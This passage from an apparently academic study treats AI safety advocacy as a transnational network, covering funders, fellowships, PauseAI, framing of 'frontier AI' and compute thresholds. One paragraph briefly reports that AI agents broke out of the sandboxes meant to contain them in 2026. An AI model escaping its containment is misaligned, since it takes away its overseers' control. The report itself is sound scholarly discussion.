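- $55 million in 2019 and $42 million in 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington
- nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022
- $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, in late 2022
- $15.5 million in 2023 to RAND, the research institute that had employed Wohlstetter, of which $5.5 million was for AI and the rest for biosecurity

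These add up to about $151 million, all for American recipients. The Citizens found much smaller sums going abroad: $2.4 million to Mila in Montreal and $1.25 million to Krueger. Neither list is a fair sample, because Politico was investigating Washington and The Citizens was investigating one Taskforce. Still, nothing in either list suggests that American donors were funding a movement in Europe on the same scale as at home.

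A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress and federal agencies. Horizon recruited fellows with technical knowledge and paid for them to work in Senate offices, in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks. By October 2023, more than a dozen AI fellows held such posts. Open Philanthropy also funded a fellowship that prepared Europeans for technology policy jobs in Brussels.

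The grant to OpenAI still divides the field. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so hastened the danger the donor feared. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the $30 million elsewhere, perhaps a little later, and that the grant gave people who cared about safety some say in the company. Campos and Schiff use the dispute to explain why the field finds it hard to learn from its spending. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the grant, and the catastrophe all sides want to prevent would happen only once.

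The ties in these accounts are numerous enough for a rough calculation. Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Alignment Research Center and the Taskforce make fifteen possible pairs. The two investigations and Campos and Schiff's history together document a tie in ten:

- Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant, had an officer on Anthropic's board and had funded a Taskforce researcher, and its former head advised the Alignment Research Center.
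- Former OpenAI staff founded both Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center.
- The Taskforce had arrangements with the three companies and with the Alignment Research Center.

The density is therefore 20/30, or 0.67. It would be lower with a stricter definition of a tie or with lesser-known organisations in the sample, and nobody appears to have measured the whole field. Still, the figure suggests that the centre of the network was closely connected by 2023. The Taskforce had ties to all five of the other organisations, while Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had four each.

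### Chapters with a revocable name

Advocacy groups later opened permanent offices. ControlAI lobbies legislators in London and Washington, and the Future of Life Institute has policy staff in Brussels. In Paris, Campos's SaferAI and the French Center for AI Safety do research and advise officials. Most of these groups employ specialists and have few or no ordinary members.

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI on Discord, an online chat service, in 2023, and by mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries. It wants a binding treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a long fundraising appeal by two of its staff, da Rui and Fournes, describes how it works. The whole organisation had spent less than $600,000 in three years, less than a fiftieth of Open Philanthropy's single grant to OpenAI.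 PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leaders.

PauseAI is a federation whose national groups all sign up to the same mission, public positions and code of conduct. Groups may add to these but not contradict them, and otherwise choose their own activities. They use the name under a licence that the global office can revoke, and they pass important press enquiries to its communications director. Until the end of 2025 about twenty volunteers steered the organisation, with different people at each meeting. A small paid team now steers it and reports to a board.

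These arrangements are stricter than the loose, voluntary ties that Keck and Sikkink had in mind. Da Rui and Fournes defend them as a precaution. They fear that a fast-growing movement could drift into general hostility to technology or attract people who advocate violence, and that the damage would spread to every chapter.

PauseAI's chapters exchange services with one another. About eighty people from fifteen countries attended a training conference in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium. Twelve chapters campaigned together on the New Delhi summit and prompted thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The French group turned its campaign on the G7 summit into a kit for other chapters to copy. PauseAI also held what it calls the largest AI safety protest so far, with 300 participants, in London in February 2026. That is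 a small crowd by the standards of most causes, but only a handful of people came to its first protest in May 2023.

### What the disarmament campaigns suggest

The same few people turn up repeatedly in AI safety, and a study of older campaigns suggests that this is normal rather than a peculiarity of a young field with a dominant donor. In *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) examined six international campaigns, against landmines, cluster munitions, the small arms trade, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in towns, and autonomous weapons ("killer robots"). To find the best-connected groups, they mapped the hyperlinks between the sites of the partners listed on each campaign's website. They then interviewed people from those groups and traced the careers of leading campaigners through online profiles and earlier studies.

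They expected new coalitions to form among groups that already knew each other, even if those groups knew little about the weapon. They also expected campaigners to reuse familiar arguments, and to start a new campaign when the last one ended and staff became free, whether or not the public was paying attention.

The campaign against killer robots is the most relevant case because nobody had yet used the weapons, so there were no victims to photograph. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, began calling for international rules in 2007 and founded a committee with three other academics in 2009. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross rejected the issue as "too science-fiction". In March 2012 Article 36, a small British group founded by veterans of the campaign against cluster bombs, called publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch published its own report that November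 and helped launch a coalition in April 2013. Seven of the eight groups on the coalition's steering committee came from the circle of groups that had campaigned against landmines, and several had never worked on autonomous weapons.

Other scholars say the issue took off because Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross finally approved it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think Human Rights Watch acted because it did not want a smaller rival to decide how everyone else would discuss the issue. The date of Article 36's announcement supports their view, as does the recollection of Human Rights Watch's coordinator that a memo on the subject had circulated for a year "with no particular urgency".

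The evidence on membership is stronger than the evidence on timing. A hyperlink shows only that one group's web editor knew of another group, but the interviews and careers support the same conclusion. The killer robots campaign began while two others were still running, so free staff cannot explain its timing, and the study instead attributes it to rivalry between groups. All six cases became campaigns, so they cannot show whether old ties make a campaign more likely. Testing that would require studying well-connected groups that considered an issue and decided not to campaign on it.

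Relying on friends had a drawback. Some groups had joined the killer robots committee because a colleague asked them to, and they put little work into it. Campaigners interviewed for the study said that three simultaneous campaigns were competing for the same money. AI safety depends on a small circle of donors and advisers, which carries a similar risk.

### The investigations of 2023

Just before the Bletchley summit, reporters in Washington and London presented these ties as bought influence. Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of the three senators leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI law. Another senator, Richard Blumenthal, was proposing licences for companies developing advanced AI, and his Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, had sent a licensing plan to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep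 it off the public internet.

Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, objected that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that a focus on extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Those companies included OpenAI and Anthropic, and the funders' ties to Anthropic made her suspicion plausible. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president.

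Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not choose which offices fellows joined. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that other groups also fund congressional fellows and that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the richest companies and so help smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND said that its funders had no influence over its findings, and that Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished.

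Horizon's reply on screening is the weakest of these. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. However, Politico showed where the fellows worked and who paid them, but not that any of them had changed a bill. One fellow, in Senator Todd Young's office, worked mainly on biotechnology. Both sides agreed that Congress had too few staff who understood the technology, and this shortage is probably a better explanation than a plot for why the fellows were welcomed.

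In London, Byline Times published The Citizens' findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, and the case was weaker. Its strongest point concerned Clifford, whose firm had raised £130 million the year before from investors including two of DeepMind's founders. The allegation about Bengio was that Google had given Mila about $10 million since 2016. Yet in March 2023 he had signed an open letter asking companies, including Google, to pause the training of their largest models. Byline Times also wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with money and careers. The Citizens' list does not separate research funding from personal income, and grants of that size normally pay for a laboratory.

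The government department responsible for the Taskforce did not answer the journalists' questions about its conflict-of-interest rules or Christiano's possible financial interest in OpenAI. Its earlier progress report had said only that appointments followed the usual policy. The critics' description of the Taskforce was incomplete, because its board also included a senior doctor and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But the department chose not to disclose members' holdings.

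### Company ties and instrumental goals

Keck and Sikkink call banks and multinationals instrumental. If the network includes companies' money and staff, part of it may belong in the same category. The companies surely do, whatever their founders believe. Donors, researchers and officials who have worked for companies or invested in them are harder to classify.

A career interest is not enough to exclude someone from an advocacy network. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen avoided that term for the disarmament groups because its definition stresses causes that are hard to explain by self-interest, and they found campaigners choosing issues that suited their skills and prospects. But excluding people for this would leave few professional activists. Profit is different because it can change what a person recommends.

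Statements people make against their own interests are better evidence of their motives than their past employers are, and the record is mixed. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to require licences, which might have protected his company, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to develop tools for slowing AI down, Fortune (2026) reported. Their plan would bind every company at once, so no employer would lose ground to a rival, but it would still cost the industry money, which makes the letter hard to read as lobbying for profit.

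The advocates with the weakest company ties have the least money. PauseAI, which asks for the policy that companies would find most costly, said in mid-2026 that its funds would run out that October. The instrumental label therefore fits the part of the network closest to industry better than the network as a whole. Undisclosed interests would remain a problem even if everyone involved were sincere, because officials cannot judge advice properly without knowing who pays the adviser.

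### Unions, churches and rights groups

Until 2026 AI safety had many researchers and donors but few of the churches and trade unions that Keck and Sikkink list as network members. That changed in March with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its roughly forty organisational backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the main US union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies both back it, as do PauseAI, ControlAI, Krueger's Evitable and the Future of Life Institute, which describes the choice as between AI that replaces people and AI that strengthens them.

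Most of these backers are American, so the declaration widened the network mainly within the United States. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (July 2026) had more international aims. Its supporters asked governments and companies for a coordinated, verifiable slowdown of frontier AI, and cited Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*.

Digital rights groups were more reluctant to join, because many saw AI safety as a rival for attention. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch accepted that long-term risks deserve study but complained that the schools of thought behind AI safety receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, and Musk and Altman publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for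 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Two days later the American group Fight for the Future published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), which also told its supporters to demand strict regulation.

On 29 September a coalition of civil society groups called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. The headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the size of the coalition. The full text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), from a Nigerian group that defends press freedom. The signatories work on digital rights, labour, gender, race, education and the environment. They asked governments to start negotiating a binding agreement, companies to stop work, and investors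 to suspend funding. They would lift the moratorium only after five changes:

1. independent experts certify advanced models before release, and check that people can contain them and shut them down;
2. companies publish their spending on safety, their failed tests and serious incidents;
3. companies take legal responsibility for preventing human rights and environmental harm, with civil and criminal liability for executives;
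4. governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it;
5. governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The first and fourth conditions could have come from an AI safety institute. The third comes from the campaign to make companies accountable for human rights, and few AI safety groups had made it a priority.

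The disarmament study accounts well for who joined the moratorium. In 2025, Media Rights Agenda had already signed a call for international limits on AI (*MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'*). More than 70 organisations supported that call, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The moratorium's signatories also cited, as part of their own earlier work, a joint statement on military AI that Amnesty International published in June, *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026). The study accounts less well for when they joined. The moratorium came 17 days after Amodei's appeal, and its text opens by treating the companies' change of mind as a significant admission. An outside event seems to have set the date, as older theories of campaigning would predict.

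Shared signatures are a poor measure of a network's density. If signing the same text counts as a link, sixty signatories have 1,770 links and a density of 1, though many may never have spoken to each other. Density is also harder to maintain as a network grows. A density of 0.4 requires four links among five groups and eighteen among ten.

Differing values are a further difficulty. A PauseAI organiser in Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. PauseAI wants to stay separate from general opposition to the technology, whereas the rights groups list fraud, surveillance and lost jobs alongside the threat to human existence. The two sides can ask for the same moratorium and still disagree about when to end it. Someone worried only about losing control of AI could accept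 a resumption once models were provably containable, while the rights groups would still want executives to face liability first.

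## How the ideas and words of AI safety crossed borders

Money and staff can link organisations in several countries, but a campaign also needs facts that its allies trust and words that they understand. In Keck and Sikkink's theory, activists supply the facts through information politics, and they use symbolic politics to make those facts matter to people far away.

Activists gain influence by supplying information that governments and newspapers often can't get elsewhere. They usually combine figures, which show how large a problem is, with testimony about what it did to one person. Their reports must be accurate enough to survive the target's denials and dramatic enough for newspapers to print, and these requirements often conflict. Testimony also changes as it passes from a witness to a local group and then to a foreign organisation, whose editors choose the parts that their own public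 will understand.

Symbolic politics often starts from an event that activists can interpret. During the hot summer of 1988, American television viewers saw the Brazilian rainforest burning, and that December gunmen murdered Chico Mendes, the leader of a rubber tappers' union in the Amazon. Keck and Sikkink think the fires and the heat together may have convinced many Americans that deforestation and global warming were linked, and that the murder cemented the belief that something was badly wrong. Somebody had to make these connections, because people could otherwise have seen the heatwave as ordinary weather and the murder as a local feud.

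### What a frame must do

Activists make such connections by framing an issue, which means presenting it in a particular way. Keck and Sikkink expect activists who frame an issue effectively to show that the problem is neither natural nor accidental, identify who is responsible, and propose a credible solution.

Their best-known example is the renaming of female circumcision. Until the mid-1970s, few outsiders apart from doctors and anthropologists knew much about the practice, and those who did used that term or clinical ones. From 1974 a network of women's and human rights groups called it female genital mutilation. The new name broke the comparison with male circumcision, which most outsiders saw as a private or religious matter, and suggested castration instead. It also classed the practice as violence against women. A mutilation is something a person inflicts and a government can forbid,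 so the name largely met all three demands.

It did not persuade everyone. Earlier campaigners had met fierce resistance from Africans who saw their efforts as cultural imperialism. According to the notes on the book at adambrown.info, Keck and Sikkink conclude that grouping the practice with rape and domestic abuse defused this criticism, because campaigners were now also condemning what men did in the campaigners' own countries.

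Showing that a frame crossed a border is harder than showing that two countries use similar words. In 2023, officials in London, Brussels and Washington were reading the same newspapers and could have reached the same idea separately. An acknowledged quotation proves that one text borrowed from another. Without one, copying is more likely if the wording is unusual or the same person worked on both texts, and the dates of the texts can at least rule out copying in one direction.

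### The extinction warning

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". The letter meets Keck and Sikkink's three demands well, since it blames a race between laboratories and proposes that they stop. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no major laboratory paused.

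On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit whose funding Politico had traced to Open Philanthropy, released a 22-word statement. As given in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable dangers. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of three leading AI companies, none of whom had signed the March letter.

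The sentence accuses nobody and proposes no policy, so it fails two of the three demands on a frame. This probably helped the company heads to sign it. Its symbolic force comes from the comparison. Three years after the Covid pandemic began, readers had seen governments ignore an unlikely danger until it arrived, as the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post that announced the sentence on the forum LessWrong, openly stated the aim of bringing the risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that mainstream politicians can safely discuss.

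The center also used signatures for information politics. It could not offer victims' testimony, so it offered the names of people whose judgement might count, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. It confirmed each name by email or personal contact. The March letter had shown the need for this when its early list included false signatures, such as one for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

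Two political leaders then repeated the sentence in full. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* and credited "leading AI developers, academics and experts". Sunak quoted it at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), and credited AI experts. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never materialise.

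Both speeches used the same 22 words and acknowledged their source, so the sentence clearly travelled from San Francisco to Strasbourg and London. Its effect on policy is much less certain. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the British government had announced its Taskforce on 24 April 2023, five weeks before the statement. Sunak had also met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and Downing Street's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. The statement seems mainly to have given both leaders a respectable authority to cite for a concern that already suited their plans.

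Both leaders based their arguments on who the signatories were. Von der Leyen had remarked at the G20 summit, three days before her address, that even the makers of AI were asking politicians to regulate it. Sunak said that leaders had to take the risks seriously when the biggest developers warned of them. Neither endorsed a pause, and Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

Von der Leyen and Sunak also both called in their speeches for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments. The source of this shared idea cannot be traced in the same way. Von der Leyen spoke six weeks before Sunak, and his staff may have noticed her proposal. But the panel is the obvious model for anyone who wants scientists to advise many governments at once, and neither leader credited anyone else with the idea.

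The more detailed frame thus spread less well than the sparser one. The March letter told governments whom to blame and what to do, so it was awkward for a minister to quote with approval. Keck and Sikkink's three demands may be a better guide to what campaigners need to mobilise supporters than to what officials will repeat.

### "Frontier AI"

The word "frontier" spread less directly. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, Schneier on Security, 2024) dates "frontier AI" to 2018 at the latest. It became a policy term in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined it as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's 24 contributors came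 from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Leung, who worked at OpenAI and later joined the British Taskforce, was one of the six lead authors, and the acknowledgements thank Clark of Anthropic and Karnofsky and Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It also published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites alongside the July paper as a source of possible safety requirements. In November the governments at Bletchley used the word "frontier" in their joint declaration. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024.

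| Date | Text | Models that count as "frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | Foundation models that could have severely dangerous abilities |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Large models that surpass the most advanced existing ones and can do many kinds of task |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | General-purpose models that match or surpass the most advanced ones, plus some narrow systems that could cause harm |
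| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | General-purpose models or systems that match or surpass the most advanced ones |

The word "frontier" changed meaning as it spread. Anderljung and colleagues included possible danger in their definition, whereas the companies defined the frontier by ability alone, and governments largely followed the companies. Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated this choice in their July paper. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by new and broad abilities, because a regulator cannot easily tell in advance whether a model will be dangerous.

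The Bletchley Declaration and the forum's definition both describe models that perform "a wide variety of tasks" and compare them with the capabilities "present in" the most advanced models. The overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since the British government was negotiating with the same four companies for access to their models. It does not show who copied whom, because both may have used an earlier draft.

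The term "frontier AI" was less widely used in Brussels. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that the British summit focused on "frontier AI models", while "general-purpose AI" was a central category of the EU's AI Act. European negotiators had been using the EU term since 2022. Anderljung and colleagues explained in a footnote that they avoided "general-purpose AI" so that readers would not confuse their subject with the EU's.

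People in the field chose these words deliberately. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, compares six candidates, including "superintelligence", and finds "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced current models, but adds that governance should cover other models too. The women's groups made the same kind of choice in the 1970s, but "mutilation" is an accusatory word, whereas companies were happy to put "frontier" in the name of their own association. Sanders and Schneier object to "frontier" for that reason, arguing that the idea of a frontier has served to justify land grabs and exploitation in American history and could do the same for AI companies.

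### Counting operations

The compute threshold is a rule that applies to a model once its developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train it. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the simple arithmetic steps that make up training. A threshold of 10²⁶ means a one followed by 26 zeros.

In its March letter, the Future of Life Institute had asked governments to track "large pools of computational capability", without giving a number. In July, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. They estimated that this much computation would cost about $100 million or more, so a threshold at that level would spare universities and small firms. A developer can also estimate the figure before training starts, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. But algorithms improve, so the same computation produces a more capable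 model every year. Another developer could also download a free model trained with slightly less computation than the threshold and train it further.

On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The July paper also used 10²⁶, but this is weak evidence of copying, because anyone who wanted a round number just beyond the models of 2023 would have chosen it. Even by July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above that threshold. In December Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft the order. This is better evidence that the wider network contributed, because it identifies people who were in a position to pass on the idea.

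The EU's version cannot have come from the American order, since the EU's appeared first. Spain held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, where national governments negotiate, and on 17 October it circulated a paper on possible compromises over the AI Act, Euractiv reported. Hub France IA (2023), a French AI association, described the plan in a joint statement with other groups. "Very capable foundation models" would be identified by computing power and face extra requirements. As often happens when a technical idea spreads quickly, the statement got a small detail wrong. It explained the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, whereas the eventual rule counts all the operations used in training.

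Google (2023) told negotiators that thresholds based on computing power were unsuitable and recommended a code of practice that regulators would write with industry. Two employees of its subsidiary Google DeepMind contributed to the July paper. Their contribution did not commit their employer, but it shows that researchers inside a company can spread an idea that its lobbyists oppose.

Google lost that argument. The *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a negotiating text from December, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The final Act kept this rule, which triggers extra duties. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. It is unclear who suggested the method to the Spanish officials, so the evidence supports a shared set of ideas in 2023 better than a particular chain of influence.

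Since then, the method has spread much further than any particular threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. The thresholds above which training would be illegal range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. Two of the four would require licences or monitoring from 10²⁵, the EU's figure.

The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats the order as a precedent because it showed that officials could administer such reporting, even if nobody had tested whether companies would report honestly. In September 2025 California adopted a law that defined "frontier" models by the same 10²⁶ operations, so both the word and the number remained in use after the federal policy ended.

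The thresholds are becoming outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ and 81 would exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the European threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and member governments had urged it to.

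### Harm that people can picture

Keck and Sikkink argue that advocacy networks are best suited to issues that involve either bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short and clear causal chain leads to whoever is responsible, or legal equality of opportunity, as in the campaigns for women's votes. A torturer is clearly responsible for the harm. Activists could also convince people that the World Bank was responsible for villages flooded by a dam it had paid for, but they found it much harder to blame the International Monetary Fund for food riots, because several decisions by other people came between the Fund's actions and the riots.

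AI safety does badly on Keck and Sikkink's test because the chain from a training run to a death is long and disputed. The potential victims are all of humanity, which is not an especially vulnerable group and is hard to pity. Under their theory, leaders should have ignored the warning, but two were quoting it within five months.

One explanation is that the signatories' standing gave this campaign the persuasive force that victims give others. Another is that officials shortened the causal chain by emphasizing more familiar dangers. Sunak's list of dangers began with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ended with loss of control, which he presented as the most extreme and least likely case. Biden's order set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a poison is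 a familiar villain with identifiable victims, and the harm is easy to explain.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also warned of a harm that had not yet happened, but one that was far easier to picture. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones recognise students' faces and kill them with explosive charges, and campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Viewers could understand it without knowing how machine learning works. It was harder to say who would be responsible for such a killing, because a commander, a programmer and a manufacturer might each blame the others. Campaigners argued that this was a reason not to use the weapons.

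Yet a vivid harm was not enough to win a treaty. Governments held an informal meeting of experts on these weapons in 2014 and began formal talks in 2017, but by 2024 they still had not agreed on one, largely because the military powers developing such weapons did not want it. The short-chain claim is more convincing about how an issue gets attention than about how a campaign wins.

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke out of the restricted settings meant to contain them. The best-known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. People warning about loss of control could now cite real events at named companies as well as forecasts. Palladium's sceptical essay *Frontier Panic* describes Anthropic as increasingly presenting "misbehaving agents" as a catastrophic risk. Keck and Sikkink describe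 this same step, from an incident to an interpretation of what it means.

The incidents are limited as symbols because they show an agent leaving its confinement but no one it hurt, and readers can interpret them as ordinary security failures that better engineering would prevent. The essay compares the spread of AI warnings to the way headlines and protests once amplified one another over the climate. That comparison may describe the publicity fairly, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the agents were.

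Other advocates have made a shorter argument by pointing to what companies intend. On 29 April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese experts to the US Capitol to discuss uncontrolled AI. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, praised him and argued that nobody could dismiss the consequences of superintelligence as science fiction while the industry treated it as a business plan. The objection is an old one, since Human Rights Watch once declined to take up killer robots because they seemed too much like science fiction. A company's published ambitions answer it better than a film does.

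### The present-harms objection

Critics object that the extinction frame drew attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made this point at the time of the Bletchley summit when she asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs: "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads the remark as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety. It was also good symbolic politics, because it applied the other side's word, "existential", to a harm with one victim, one culprit and a short causal chain between them.

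The fullest statement of the objection is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp of the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch. It criticizes longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Longtermists multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the number of lives at stake. If extinction would prevent ten trillion future lives, then cutting its probability by one in a million would be worth ten million lives, which would outweigh almost any present injustice. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probability is a guess, however exact it looks, and that respect for people's rights is not a quantity that larger numbers can outweigh.

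They also think the frame suits companies. An AI developer can fund research on a distant catastrophe and appear responsible, while a rule against discrimination or exploitation would cost it money now. They accuse people who talk about superintelligence of treating it as inevitable, which shifts the debate from whether to build it to how to make it safe. Such talk fails Keck and Sikkink's first requirement for a frame because it makes a human decision look like a fact of nature. This criticism is fair for many company statements, but it does not apply to those who signed the pause letter, because they were asking developers to stop.

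The argument about future generations also does not apply to much of the AI safety case. People who think AI might kill everyone now alive can want to prevent it without any calculation about the unborn, and neither Sunak nor the Center for AI Safety offered one. The advocates also acknowledged present harms. The center said in its press release that it was crucial to address the damage AI was already doing, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention.

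Press releases are easy to write, so what governments did matters more. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, argues that the two concerns belong in separate laws. Rules for frontier models deal with mass casualties and similar disasters and apply to how companies build a model, while rules on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data apply to how people use one. Biden's order contained both kinds, and Wang describes its notion of safety as ranging from civil rights and jobs to biological weapons. On that evidence, the extinction frame joined the older agenda in Washington rather than replacing it.

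The public also seems able to worry about both catastrophe and immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States different kinds of news headlines about AI. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group was more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. But Müller and Spielkamp complained mainly about the attention of ministers and donors, which an experiment on readers cannot measure. They cite Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety and a fellow it funded in the Senate.

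Whether that money displaced anything depends on where it would otherwise have gone, and a donor chiefly worried about extinction might well have spent it on preventing pandemics. The critics have a stronger case about officials' time, because a summit has a fixed number of hours. The British government focused the Bletchley programme on frontier AI and left most questions of bias, employment and surveillance to other meetings.

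## The boomerang pattern: seeking allies abroad against one's own government

When Sunak quoted the extinction warning, he had already met the heads of three of the companies whose leaders signed it. Keck and Sikkink's best-known idea, the boomerang pattern, describes people with no such access, who cannot get a hearing from their own government and look for somebody abroad who can. It has four steps:

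1. State A blocks a group of its own citizens by ignoring or repressing them.
2. The group takes its evidence to allies abroad.
3. The allies press their own governments or an international organisation.
4. Those governments or that organisation press state A.

The name comes from the path of the claim, which leaves state A and comes back with more force behind it.

### Orlov and the Helsinki Accords

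In August 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly every country in Europe signed the Helsinki Final Act, or Helsinki Accords. Soviet leaders wanted the other signatories to accept Europe's postwar borders, and in return they promised to respect human rights, though the agreement was not legally binding.

Soviet activists had been organising on and off for more than a decade by 1976, and had demonstrated in Pushkin Square in December 1965. But the state controlled the courts, the newspapers and the police, so activists had nobody at home to appeal to. In May 1976 Yuri Orlov, a Moscow physicist, and ten others announced a group that would collect evidence of violations of the human rights commitments in the Helsinki Accords and send it to the governments that had signed them. Members of what became known as the Moscow Helsinki Group wrote reports on political prisoners,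 divided families and persecuted believers, and passed them to Western embassies and journalists.

Allies in Washington were ready for the reports. Millicent Fenwick, a member of Congress, had met dissidents in Moscow in August 1975 and then proposed a commission to monitor the accords. Congress created it in 1976. When the signatories met in Belgrade in October 1977 to review their progress, the American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, criticised the Soviet Union for its treatment of dissidents.

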